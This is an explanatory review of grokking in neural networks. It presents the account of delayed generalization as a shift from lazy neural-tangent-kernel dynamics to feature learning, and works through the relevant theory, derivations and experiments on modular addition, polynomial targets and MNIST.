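# Grokking as a transition from lazy kernel dynamics to feature learning

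## What are grokking, the lazy regime and feature learning?

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training examples early but does well on new examples only much later, as some networks do. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training by gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss, a measure of error on the training examples. Researchers hold back other examples, the test set, to check whether the network has learned a rule or only memorized the answers. Performance on the two sets usually improves at roughly the same time. A network that groks reaches near-perfect training accuracy while its test accuracy is still close to chance. Test accuracy can stay there for many times the number of steps the network took to fit the training examples, and then it climbs, sometimes to 100%.

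Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, to fill in the blanks in operation tables. In their most striking run, they used division modulo 97 and trained on half of the table. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely moved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up.

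### Modular addition

Most later work uses addition instead of division. Adding two numbers modulo p means taking the remainder after dividing their sum by p, so 60 + 50 is 13 when p is 97. The full table for p = 97 has 97² = 9,409 entries. The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of 96 zeros and a single 1, so a pair of numbers takes 194 entries. This encoding contains no information about the order of the numbers, such as 5 coming after 4. Experimenters train the network on a random part of the table and test it on the rest.

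Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units on 40% of this table. The network fitted the training pairs within a million steps, but test accuracy stayed near chance until roughly ten times as many steps, when it jumped to 100%. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, also found a delay in a smaller network with 100 hidden units and p = 23, trained on 90% of the 529 pairs. Lyu and colleagues used a classification loss and a small penalty on large weights, whereas Kumar and colleagues used squared error and no penalty.

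During the delay, training accuracy is already at its maximum, so it gives no sign that test accuracy will later improve. According to the lazy-to-rich account, the network first fits the training data with the features it had at random initialization, then slowly learns better ones during the delay. Defining those initial features precisely takes a little calculus.

### The linearized network and its kernel

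Write f(w, x) for the network's output on input x with weights w, and w₀ for the initial weights. If the weights have not moved far, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) has one entry for each weight, which measures how much the output on x would change if that weight moved a little. In this approximation, these entries act as features of x that stay fixed during training. The output can still be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weights, and training only changes how much each feature contributes.

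The inner product of two such gradients measures how alike two inputs look to the network:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′).

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a measure of similarity between two inputs, x and x′. The NTK is large when a weight change that raises the output on x also raises the output on x′. A kernel method is any predictor that fixes such a similarity measure before training and then predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. The linearized network is a kernel method.

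The kernel also sets the speed of learning. Take the squared loss ½ Σᵢ rᵢ², where rᵢ = f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ is the error on training example i. With very small steps, gradient descent moves the weights at the rate −Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(w, xᵢ). Multiplying this by the gradient at some input x gives the rate at which the output there changes:

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) rᵢ.

This becomes dr/dt = −Kr for all n training examples, where K is now the n × n matrix of similarities. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the examples that K only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue Λ. The part of the error along this eigenvector therefore shrinks as e^(−Λt), and a pattern with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller takes 100 times as long to shrink by the same factor. On a batch of 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so a fixed-kernel network would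 shrink the first error pattern about 42 times as fast as the second.

All of this holds without the Taylor approximation if K is computed from the current weights at every moment. The approximation comes in only when K is assumed to keep its initial value.

If all the kernel's eigenvalues are positive, every error pattern eventually fades during training, so a network with a fixed kernel can fit any labels, even random ones. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the features suit the task, and memorization can be explained as ordinary kernel behavior.

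### Why kernels learn some targets from few examples and not others

A kernel method predicts outputs for new inputs using the kernel's measure of their similarity to the training examples. It fits the training data as far as it can with the kernel's eigenfunctions that have large eigenvalues, a preference known as spectral bias. A few examples are enough to learn a rule that is one of these functions, but the number needed grows roughly as 1/Λ when the rule's eigenvalue Λ is small.

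Kumar and colleagues cite results that the NTK needs on the order of dᵏ examples to learn a polynomial of degree k in d random inputs, while two-layer networks that learn features can learn it from on the order of d. For a quadratic in 100 inputs, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples versus 100. Their main model is a polynomial regression problem with a number of training examples between these two requirements.

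Modular addition is hard for kernels for a different reason. One-hot codes carry no order, so the kernel of a very wide network at random initialization depends only on whether two pairs share their first number and whether they share their second. It treats 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 as no more alike than 3 + 5 and 4 + 90, although the first two have the same answer. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this symmetry to prove that a kernel method that treats all relabelings of the numbers alike needs at least a constant fraction of all p² pairs for training. With fewer, its expected squared error is at least half that of a predictor that always outputs zero. The paper also gives an upper bound showing that networks outside the kernel regime can generalize from a fraction of the pairs that shrinks as p grows.

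The theorem is about squared error, while grokking plots usually show accuracy. A classifier can have a large squared error and still give the right answer the highest score, and Mohamadi and colleagues left open whether kernels must also have low accuracy.

### Lazy and rich training

Any smooth model stays close to its linearization for the first few steps of training. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) used the term lazy training for the less expected case where the two stay close until training stops. The model's output may change enough to fit every example while the gradients that serve as its features hardly change. Jacot and colleagues had proved that this happens in the limit of infinite width, where the kernel stays constant throughout training. Chizat and colleagues argued that the more fundamental cause is how the model's output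 is scaled.

Their argument is short for a model with one weight. Suppose the output is wrong by an amount e and changes by s for each unit of movement in the weight. The weight has to move about e/s. If the slope s itself changes at rate q, this movement alters it by qe/s, which as a share of s is

qe/s².

When this ratio is far below 1, the model can eliminate its error before its slope changes noticeably. For a full network, the ratio uses norms instead of single numbers. A small ratio is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary.

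The model f = α(w² − 1), with output scale α, starts at w = 1, where its output is 0, and is trained toward a target of 1. Its derivative with respect to w is 2αw, and the kernel is the square of that, 4α²w². The model fits the target when w² = 1 + 1/α, so the kernel grows by a factor of 1 + 1/α during training. At α = 1 it doubles. At α = 100 it grows by only 1%, and the weight moves from 1 to about 1.005. Linearizing the model around w = 1 gives nearly the same final weight at α = 100, but at α = 1 it gives 1.5 instead of the true 1.41.

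Kumar and colleagues list four ways to make a network lazy, and small variants of this model show all of them:

| Way to induce laziness | Model and start | Target | Solution | Growth of kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large output scale α | α(w² − 1), w = 1 | 1 | w² = 1 + 1/α | 1/α |
| Small labels | w² − 1, w = 1 | 1/α | w² = 1 + 1/α | 1/α |
| Large initial weights, scale κ | w² − κ², w = κ | 1 | w² = κ² + 1 | 1/κ² |
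| Large width m | (1/√m) Σ(wᵢ² − 1), all wᵢ = 1 | 1 | wᵢ² = 1 + 1/√m | 1/√m |

In the last row, each of the m units has to contribute only a little, so each weight moves only a little. This depends on the factor 1/√m. If the factor were 1/m, every weight would have to reach wᵢ² = 2, so the kernel would double at any width. Chizat and colleagues identify 1/m as the critical scaling, at which very wide networks do not become lazy.

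The model leaves out the most important part of a real network. Its kernel is a single number, which can grow but can't change direction. With many inputs, the kernel is a matrix, and it can change so that inputs with the same answer become more similar under it. This kind of change helps on test data.

Raising α also scales up the network's random initial output, so Kumar and colleagues subtract that output. They also divide the learning rate by α², because the kernel grows as α² and would otherwise speed up early training. With both corrections, runs at different α begin at the same speed.

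In the opposite regime, called the rich regime or feature learning, the kernel changes substantially in response to the data. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyzed a network in which the size of the initial weights alone determines the regime. The network computes a linear function of d inputs, but each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights, and all weights start at κ. There are more inputs than examples, so many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Training converges to the set with the smallest sum of squares when κ is large, and to the set with the smallest sum of absolute values when κ is near zero. Minimizing the sum of absolute values favors solutions in which most coefficients are zero. If the true rule uses only r of the d inputs, learning it takes on the order of r log d examples with small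 κ and on the order of d with large κ.

A moderately large κ gives almost exactly the kernel solution, but coming equally close to the rich limit can require an exponentially small κ. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this is why the rich limit has been hard to show cleanly in experiments. Most real training runs fall between the two limits.

A network that is lazy enough never groks. For squared error, Chizat and colleagues proved that if α is large enough and the network has enough weights to fit any labels, it stays near its linearization however long it trains, so it keeps the test error that the initial kernel gives it. On this account, grokking needs a network lazy enough to fit the training data before its features change, but not so lazy that they never change.

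### Alignment, weight decay, homogeneity, implicit bias and margin

Kernel-task alignment measures how well the kernel suits the labels before any features have changed. It equals yᵀKy / (‖K‖‖y‖²), where y is the vector of labels and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. If y is an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue Λ, the alignment is Λ/‖K‖, so it is higher for patterns that kernel training fits faster.

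Weight decay adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which pulls every weight toward zero. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other changes they tried. However, their million-step run on division didn't use weight decay.

A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c to the power L. Networks with L layers of weights, ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) and no bias terms have this property. Scaling up their initial weights by κ therefore acts like multiplying the output scale α by κ to the power L, so doubling the weights of a two-layer network acts like quadrupling α. Homogeneity also means that shrinking all the weights by the same factor never changes which class a classifier picks. Lyu and colleagues use this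 to argue against explanations based only on the size of the weights, because a homogeneous network can represent the same classifiers at every weight norm.

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The two solutions in Woodworth and colleagues' linear example have the same loss, so implicit bias determines which one training reaches.

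The margin of a training example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class, and the margin of a training set is the smallest margin of any example in it. A homogeneous network can increase its margin just by growing its weights, so comparisons hold the weight norm fixed. Gradient descent on the usual classification losses tends to increase the margin at fixed norm long after the network classifies every training example correctly, which is one reason the network keeps changing during the delay.

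### The proposals of 2023

Kumar and colleagues proposed the lazy-to-rich account in October 2023. They argued that a network groks when it starts in the lazy regime, its initial kernel fits the task poorly, and the training set is large enough for learned features to generalize but not so large that training and test error fall together. They also proposed it as a replacement for theories in which a falling weight norm causes the delay, because the norm rose in their modular addition run.

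Lyu and colleagues followed in November with theorems for homogeneous networks that start with large weights and train with small weight decay. Such a network first settles on a kernel solution, then moves sharply to one that favors a large margin or a small norm.

The third paper, also from October 2023, only partly fits the account. In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied four clusters of points in two classes that a straight line cannot separate. They proved that after one step of gradient descent, a two-layer network fits every training example but does no better than chance on new ones, because it is close to a linear classifier. Later steps turn its units toward the cluster centers, and it generalizes. As in the account, the network finds a simple fit first and learns useful features later. But the proof assumes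 a first step that is large compared with the initial weights, so the early classifier is not lazy in the sense of Chizat and colleagues.

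## How can late feature learning delay generalization?

The main example in the paper by Kumar and colleagues is a two-layer network learning a quadratic function. It is simple enough to work out both its kernel and its test loss by hand. The network has d inputs and m hidden units:

f(x) = (α/m) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + εh²/2.

Only the weight vectors wᵢ train. Every hidden unit feeds into the output with the same fixed weight, and ε sets how strongly the activation φ curves. The target is

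y(x) = ½(β · x)²,

where β is a fixed vector that the network has to discover. The inputs are Gaussian vectors whose entries have variance 1/d, so their length is close to 1. Training is plain gradient descent on squared error, with n fixed examples and no weight decay.

The target gives x and −x the same label, so no linear function of x helps predict it. But the activation has a linear part, which the network relies on heavily at first.

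Expanding φ shows that the output depends on the weights only through two averages over the hidden units: the vector w̄, which is the mean of the wᵢ, and the d × d matrix M, which is the mean of wᵢwᵢᵀ. In these terms,

f(x) = α w̄ · x + (αε/2) xᵀMx.

A perfect network therefore needs w̄ = 0 and M = ββᵀ/(αε). One way to meet both conditions is for half of the weight vectors to point along β and the other half to point the opposite way, all with the same length, so that their linear parts cancel and their quadratic parts add up. In a wide network at random initialization, w̄ is close to zero and M is close to the identity matrix I, which favors no direction. Feature learning here means that M changes from I toward ββᵀ.

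### What the initial kernel can learn

The gradient of the output with respect to wᵢ is (α/m)(1 + ε wᵢ · x)x. Multiplying the gradients at two inputs and summing over the units gives the kernel, up to a constant factor of α²/m:

K(x, x′) = x · x′ + ε(x · x′) w̄ · (x + x′) + ε²(x · x′) xᵀMx′.

With w̄ = 0 and M = I, this becomes the initial kernel

K(x, x′) = x · x′ + ε²(x · x′)².

A function g is an eigenfunction of this kernel if averaging K(x, x′)g(x) over random inputs x gives back Λg(x′). For a linear function such as g(x) = x₁, the squared part of the kernel averages to zero and the rest gives x′₁/d, so Λ = 1/d. For a quadratic function g(x) = xᵀAx with a symmetric matrix A, only the squared part contributes. The formula for fourth moments of Gaussian variables then gives

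(ε²/d²) [tr(A)|x′|² + 2x′ᵀAx′],

where tr(A), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the trace is zero, g is an eigenfunction with Λ = 2ε²/d². The remaining quadratic function, |x|², has the much larger eigenvalue ε²(d + 2)/d², or roughly ε²/d.

The main text of Kumar and colleagues' paper gives the trace-free eigenvalue as 2ε/d², but the appendix gives 2ε²/d², which the derivation supports. The error in the main text doesn't change how the eigenvalue depends on d, but it makes the eigenvalue ten times too large at ε = 0.1.

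The target is a sum of two eigenfunctions:

½(β · x)² = ½[(β · x)² − |β|²|x|²/d] + |β|²|x|²/(2d).

The |x|² part is almost constant because nearly all inputs have length close to 1. It is roughly the average label, and the kernel can learn it from about d examples. The trace-free bracket contains all the information about the direction of β. Given plenty of data, kernel training fits linear functions d/(2ε²) times as fast as it fits the bracket, or 5,000 times as fast for d = 100 and ε = 0.1.

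### The window of dataset sizes

By the 1/Λ rule, a network that keeps its initial kernel needs on the order of d²/(2ε²) examples to learn the target. Counting unknowns gives the same quadratic dependence on d, because a network with the fixed kernel has to fit all d(d + 1)/2 independent entries of a symmetric d × d matrix, whereas β has only d entries.

Kumar and colleagues therefore expected grokking between d and d² examples, because the data do not determine β when there are far fewer examples, and the initial features are already good enough when there are more.

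The upper end of this window follows from kernel theory. The lower end was less certain, because the results that Kumar and colleagues cite for it mostly concern online training, where each step uses fresh examples and overfitting cannot occur. Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020) came closer to the case of a fixed training set in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, which studies networks with purely quadratic units and more units than inputs. They determined how the chance that the training loss has no bad minima depends on n, d and the width of the network that generates the labels, and showed that gradient descent reaches a small test error under the same conditions.

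Kumar and colleagues trained their own model on 50, 120 and 500 examples:

- With 50, the network fitted the training data but never generalized, and its predictions on new inputs became worse than random.
- With 120, it grokked: test loss rose while training loss fell, and came down much later.
- With 500, it generalized immediately.

The order is the predicted one. Three sizes can't show whether the edges of the window really scale as d and d², though.

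### Why test loss rises before it falls

The network's error on an input is

f(x) − y(x) = α w̄ · x + ½ xᵀAx, where now A = αεM − ββᵀ.

To get the test loss, square this and average over inputs. The product of the linear and quadratic parts averages to zero, because it changes sign when x does. The Gaussian formula used for the kernel takes care of the quadratic part, and the result is

test loss = ¼[(αε tr(M) − |β|²)/d]² + ‖αεM − ββᵀ‖²/(2d²) + α²|w̄|²/d.

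The trace term is an error in total variance, which measures whether the weights have the right overall size. The ‖·‖² term, a sum of squared matrix entries, measures misalignment, or how far M is from pointing along β. The |w̄|² term is the power that the network puts into linear functions. The same formula holds for runs that subtract the initial output if w̄ and M stand for changes since the start of training.

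Any linear power adds to the test loss, regardless of the quadratic part, but it can lower the training loss. In a finite sample, the labels correlate by chance with some linear functions, and with d examples or fewer, a linear function can fit any labels exactly. The initial kernel strongly favors linear functions, so gradient descent fits these chance correlations early, which lowers the training loss and raises the test loss.

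Kumar and colleagues tracked the three parts during a run that grokked. Linear power grew first and pushed the test loss up. Between about 1,000 and 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the weights began to align with β. Misalignment then fell, linear power shrank, and the test loss finally dropped. Linear power accounted for the failure to generalize in the run with 50 examples, but with 500 examples it stayed low throughout and ended at zero.

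The equation for a single weight vector shows why the alignment is slow. Averaged over all possible inputs, gradient descent moves wᵢ at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = −(α/m) [α w̄/d + (ε/(2d²)) (tr(A) + 2A) wᵢ].

If the initial output is zero, A starts as −ββᵀ. Every weight vector then grows in proportion to its current size, and its component along β grows three times as fast as the others. When the learning rate is divided by α², as is usual, the linear part of the output changes at a rate independent of α, but growth along β is slower by a factor of α. So a lazier network fits linear functions just as fast but takes longer to align its weights with β.

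This calculation has no separate training set, so it explains the two speeds but not all of grokking. On a fixed training set, fitting the chance correlations also shrinks the errors that drive the weight updates, which should further slow the turn toward β.

By the same algebra, learning the target requires adding |β|²/(αε) to M in the direction of β, where M starts at 1. If αε is far larger than |β|², this addition is negligible, so the features and the kernel barely change and the network never groks.

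Because M appears in the kernel formula, the kernel turns when M turns. Inputs with similar values of β · x then become more alike under the kernel. Extra weight variance along β adds nine times as much to the numerator of the kernel-task alignment as the same variance in any other direction. The misalignment term in the test loss is thus this model's version of a quantity that researchers can measure in any network.

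### Other targets and training methods

Fixing the output weights keeps the formulas short, but Kumar and colleagues found the same sequence when those weights train too. The initial kernel then becomes

2x · x′ + (3ε²/2)(x · x′)² + (ε²/4)|x|²|x′|²,

which favors linear functions over trace-free quadratic ones by a factor of 2d/(3ε²), slightly more than before. Adding momentum to gradient descent made the loss curves bumpier but left the order of events alone.

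Grokking also persisted when the label depended on two or three directions instead of one, and when the target was a Hermite polynomial of degree three or four. Such polynomials are harder for gradient descent to learn because lower-degree functions give no information about the hidden direction. These runs used more data, and generalization came several thousand epochs late.

For the harder polynomials, Kumar and colleagues changed the activation to match each one. For the polynomial Hₖ, they used h + εHₖ(h)/2, so the network already contained the right curve and only had to find the direction. These runs show that the delay isn't limited to quadratics, but they don't test what happens when a network must also learn the function's shape.

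### A delay in loss, not accuracy

Accuracy has no natural definition when labels are real numbers, so grokking in this model means that training loss falls while test loss stays flat or rises, and test loss falls later.

Kumar and colleagues used a modular addition run to connect the two definitions. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 2,000 epochs, when the training loss was about 0.06. The test loss fell below that level only between epochs 3,000 and 4,000, when test accuracy began to rise. Test accuracy had looked flat until then, even though the test loss was changing, because it was already at zero and could not get worse.

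A second example shows how accuracy can mislead. One network learned to imitate another's outputs, and a prediction counted as correct if it fell within some threshold of the true value. Training and test loss fell together, but the accuracy curves from that same run showed grokking at some thresholds and not at others. Kumar and colleagues conclude that grokking in loss implies grokking in accuracy, but not the reverse. They give examples but no proof that grokking in loss implies grokking in accuracy, and a regression model cannot establish this for classifiers.

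### When do the features arrive?

Kumar and colleagues don't derive a formula for when the transition happens or exactly how many examples it needs. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) derives a time scale proportional to 1/(ηλ), but because λ is the weight decay, this result doesn't apply to a model trained without weight decay.

*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) gives a sharp prediction for the number of examples. Montanari and Wang let n and d grow at a fixed ratio n/d and train only the first layer. Their worked example uses a network with a single hidden unit and, up to scaling, the same target as Kumar and colleagues' model, which is the square of one hidden component of x.

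The analysis divides training into two phases. In the first, the gradients carry no information about the hidden direction because the target is even. After any fixed number of steps, the weights of a very large network are still almost at right angles to that direction, though they have already overfitted the training data to some extent. In the second phase, if n/d is above a threshold, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss) develops a direction of downward curvature that is correlated with the hidden direction. The weights can then move along it, which takes on the order of log d steps.

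The predicted threshold is about 6.0 examples per dimension for a GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, and about 3.6 for an activation that is nearly quadratic around zero. In simulations with d between 1,000 and 4,000, the share of successful runs jumped from near zero to near one around these values. With d = 5,000 and a GeLU unit, Montanari and Wang also measured the delay:

| Examples per dimension, n/d | What happened |
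|---|---|
| 5 | No feature learning |
| 10 | Grokking, with the transition around step 300 |
| 15 | Grokking, with the transition around step 100 |
| 50 | Fast learning, almost no gap between training and test loss |

This is the same pattern as in the runs with 50, 120 and 500 examples, except that the lower threshold can now be computed. The delay is longest just above this threshold, because the downward curvature there is hard to distinguish from the rest of the Hessian. Montanari and Wang prove the change in the Hessian after a fixed number of steps, but its link to the later course of training rests on a heuristic argument that the simulations support.

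Their example is a milder kind of grokking than the original. A single unit can't memorize ten times as many examples as it has weights, so the training loss falls only partway before the transition. The analysis also doesn't assume a lazy start. The features come late because the target's symmetry means the early gradients carry little information about the direction to be learned. Kumar and colleagues' target has the same symmetry, so laziness may not be the only thing that slows feature learning in their model.

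Earlier work on this target shows that late feature learning doesn't always produce grokking. In *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (2020), a run with 2,048 dimensions and 10 examples per dimension got stuck on a plateau. The network found the hidden direction only after one eigenvalue of the Hessian separated from the rest, around iteration 1,210. But the training loss was stuck on the plateau too. For grokking, the network must also be able to reduce its training loss before it learns features. In Kumar and colleagues' model, it can do this with linear functions.

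Early overfitting can also make the features harder to find. Montanari and Wang calculate that the Hessian of the GeLU unit points toward the hidden direction at initialization if there are about 4.35 examples per dimension (n/d). The required number rises to about 5.85 after ten steps, and its estimated limit is 6.05. *The Role of the Time-Dependent Hessian in High-Dimensional Optimization* (Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota, 2024) describes a similar range of n/d in which a downhill direction toward the target exists at the start, but in very high dimensions gradient descent fails to follow it and gets trapped.

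### Features first, overfitting later

The order of events can also be the reverse of grokking. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) analyzes training both layers of a network on labels with random noise. The label again depends on one hidden direction, but the target also has a linear part, which makes the direction easy to find. The number of examples grows in proportion to md, roughly the number of weights.

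When the output weights start small, the network learns the hidden direction early, while training and test error are still almost equal. Overfitting begins much later, after a time proportional to the width m if n/(md) is held fixed. By then the output weights have grown enough for the network to fit the noise. The test error rises, and the first-layer weights lose most of their alignment with the hidden direction. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning.

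A lazy start, with output weights on the order of √m, doesn't lead to grokking either, because the network never learns the hidden direction. It quickly learns the best linear approximation to the target, as kernel theory predicts. Its first-layer weights then move a long way, but at right angles to the hidden direction, so training error falls while test error doesn't change. If the network still hasn't fitted the noise, its output weights grow until it does, and test error rises.

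These results come from a statistical physics method that replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions. Montanari and Urbani prove only parts of this account for the original network. For example, they prove that with small initialization and a bounded activation, the gap between training and test error stays small for times well below m^(1/4). Simulations of real two-layer networks with small initialization match the predictions well.

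A lazy start therefore does not guarantee that the network will learn features later. In Montanari and Urbani's setting, unlike in Kumar and colleagues' model, the labels are noisy, the output weights can grow, and the first-layer weight vectors have a fixed length, so they cannot grow along the hidden direction as the wᵢ do in Kumar and colleagues' model. These differences could matter, but neither paper isolates which of them prevents the late transition.

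## Do output scale and initial weight size turn grokking on and off?

If a lazy start causes the delay, making a network less lazy should shorten it. Kumar and colleagues tested this by changing the output scale α in five settings. In all five, lowering α shortened the delay, and a small enough α eliminated or nearly eliminated it.

They again subtract the initial output and set the learning rate to η₀/α², where η₀ is the rate at α = 1, so that training error at first falls equally fast for every α. But the weights move at a rate proportional to (η₀/α²) · α = η₀/α. At α = 100, the network fits the data as fast as at α = 1 while its weights move a hundredth as fast. Lowering the learning rate alone would slow fitting and feature learning by the same factor, so the ratio between the time to fit the data and the time to learn features would stay the same.

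### Five experiments on the output scale

In the polynomial regression model, increasing α steadily lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss. A small α removed the delay and gave a lower final test loss. With a very large α, the network kept the poor test loss of its initial kernel, so grokking disappeared at both ends of the range. Changing α had the same effects on the two-layer network trained on modular addition.

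The third experiment used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Networks normally generalize on it without delay, but Ziming Liu and colleagues had produced a delay by enlarging the initial weights. When Kumar and colleagues kept the enlarged weights but lowered α to 0.0001, the delay disappeared, so large initial weights are not enough to cause it.

In the fourth, a student network learned to copy the outputs of a teacher network. Both had five inputs, two hidden layers of 100 tanh units and five outputs. Liu and colleagues had induced a delay by doubling the student's initial weights. Lowering α removed this delay and raising α lengthened it. This is weak evidence, because the delay appears only in accuracy and depends on the threshold for counting an answer as correct, which was 0.001.

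The last experiment is the closest to the original discovery. Neel Nanda and colleagues had studied a one-layer Transformer that groks modular addition. They trained it with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately. Kumar and colleagues found that the delay was barely visible at α = 0.15.

### Why larger weights act like a larger output scale

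Enlarging a homogeneous network's initial weights by κ acts like multiplying α by κᴸ, but it also changes the speed of training. To see by how much, write the weights as w = κv, where v starts at the usual size. The output is then

f(κv, x) = κᴸ f(v, x).

Gradient descent with small steps moves w at the rate −η∇ℓ, where ℓ is the loss and the gradient is taken with respect to w. Moving v by some amount moves w by κ times as much, so the gradient with respect to w is 1/κ times the gradient with respect to v. And v itself moves 1/κ times as fast as w. Together these give

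dv/dt = −(η/κ²) ∇ᵥ ℓ(κᴸ f(v)).

This is the equation for a network with weights of the usual size, output scale κᴸ and learning rate η/κ². Tripling the weights of a two-layer ReLU network is the same as setting the output scale α to 9 and dividing the learning rate by 9.

At an unchanged learning rate, the enlarged network starts out fitting its training data 9 times as fast as the original. To compare the two interventions fairly, an experimenter has to divide the enlarged network's learning rate by κ²ᴸ⁻², which is 9 here. The rule for α would instead divide it by α² = 81.

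When α and κ both vary, the effective output scale of a two-layer network is κ²α. Kumar and colleagues varied both on the polynomial task and found that the final test loss and the distance the weights moved, relative to their initial size, depended mainly on κ²α. The match was approximate, and the derivation doesn't predict an exact one because the activation in their polynomial model isn't homogeneous.

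Lyu and colleagues varied κ in their modular addition network from 1 to 100 times a standard initialization. The jump in test accuracy came later as κ increased. They set the second layer to zero at the start, so the initial output was zero at every κ. Without this, large random weights produced large random outputs, which made training unstable.

These runs included weight decay, which adds −ηλv to the equation above, without the factor 1/κ². The equivalent network of the usual size therefore has output scale κᴸ, learning rate η/κ² and weight decay κ²λ. Lyu and colleagues used λ = 0.0001, so their run at κ = 100 is equivalent to one with λ = 1. Larger weights take longer to decay, so a theory in which a falling weight norm causes grokking would also predict the later jump. Experiments on α separate the two explanations better because they don't change the initial weight norm.

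### Weight size relative to the target

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, combine the four ways of making a network lazy into one number, the weight-to-target ratio. They derive it from a linear network with one input and p hidden units,

f(x) = (x/Z) Σ aᵢbᵢ,

trained toward the target Sx. The constant Z divides the output, so 1/Z plays the part of α. The initial weight size is

W₀ = Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)/(2Z),

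and the ratio is W₀/S.

The model has an exact solution. Gradient descent multiplies every sum aᵢ + bᵢ by the same factor and divides every difference aᵢ − bᵢ by that factor. It follows that W² − s² stays constant, where W is the current weight size and s is the current slope of the output. If the slope starts at 0 and ends at S, the final weight size is √(W₀² + S²). The kernel is proportional to W, so training multiplies it by

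√(1 + (S/W₀)²).

The kernel grows by 0.5% at a ratio of 10 and becomes about ten times as large at a ratio of 0.1. The ratio is proportional to α and κ², and also to the square root of the width if Z = √p. It is inversely proportional to the size of the labels.

This model can't grok because its kernel can't turn, as in the earlier one-weight model. Nam and colleagues therefore tested the ratio on a four-layer tanh network with 1,000 MNIST images and initial weights five times the usual size, a setup that produced a delay. They then tried larger targets, smaller inputs, smaller initial weights and a smaller output scale, all of which lower the ratio. Each change shortened or removed the delay. They describe a single learning rate, 0.001, with the Adam optimizer, so a small output scale seems to help on MNIST even without the η₀/α² rule. It is less clear that feature learning explains this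 benefit, since the MNIST delay may be an artefact of the readout.

### Unequal layers

Two networks can start with the same function and output scale but learn features at very different speeds. For example, a ReLU unit contributes a · ReLU(w · x) to the output. Multiplying a by 3 and dividing w by 3 leaves this contribution unchanged. But the gradient for w is proportional to a, so w moves three times as fast. Because w is also a third as long, its direction turns nine times as fast.

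Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, call a start upstream if it makes the earlier layer learn faster and downstream if it favors the later layer. With equal learning rates, the difference

δ = a² − |w|²

is positive for an upstream unit and negative for a downstream one. Gradient descent with very small steps and no weight decay keeps δ constant, so the initial imbalance lasts throughout training.

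Kunin and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 50 hidden units to imitate one with 3, using 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions. They varied the overall scale and the balance separately. A small overall scale with an upstream start produced the fastest feature learning and the lowest test loss. With a downstream start, the network could be lazy even at a small overall scale, so a small α doesn't guarantee early feature learning.

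A strongly downstream start can also produce a lazy phase followed by a rich one. In Kunin and colleagues' exact solution for a single linear unit, the output weight a quickly adjusts to give the best fit that the initial direction of w allows, and w then turns toward the target at a speed proportional to 1/|δ|. In a ReLU network, the weights turn later only if the units can't fit the data with their initial directions. With enough units, the network fits all the data this way and stays lazy unless something else, such as weight decay, changes the directions.

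All of the runs by Lyu and colleagues were downstream because the second layer started at zero. Raising κ from 1 to 100 increased the effective output scale and also made |δ| 10,000 times larger. Their result shows that the two changes together delay generalization, but not how much each contributes.

Kunin and colleagues also tested balance in a one-layer Transformer on modular arithmetic. They divided its token and position embeddings, the vectors that represent the inputs, by a factor between 0.1 and 10. These embeddings contain less than 6% of the network's weights. With smaller embeddings, the network reached 99% test accuracy in substantially fewer steps. Across 25 combinations of embedding size and output scale, with five random starts for each, the network generalized fastest when both were small.

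### What else the output scale changes in a Transformer

The η₀/α² rule is correct for gradient descent on squared error. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) point out in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* that it fails for a Transformer trained with AdamW and cross-entropy. With squared error, α affects the gradient through both the output's sensitivity to the weights and the size of the error. Cross-entropy removes most of the second effect because its error for each class is the difference between a probability and a label, which can't exceed 1. AdamW removes most of what remains because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Early weight updates are therefore about the same size at every α if the learning rate is left unchanged.

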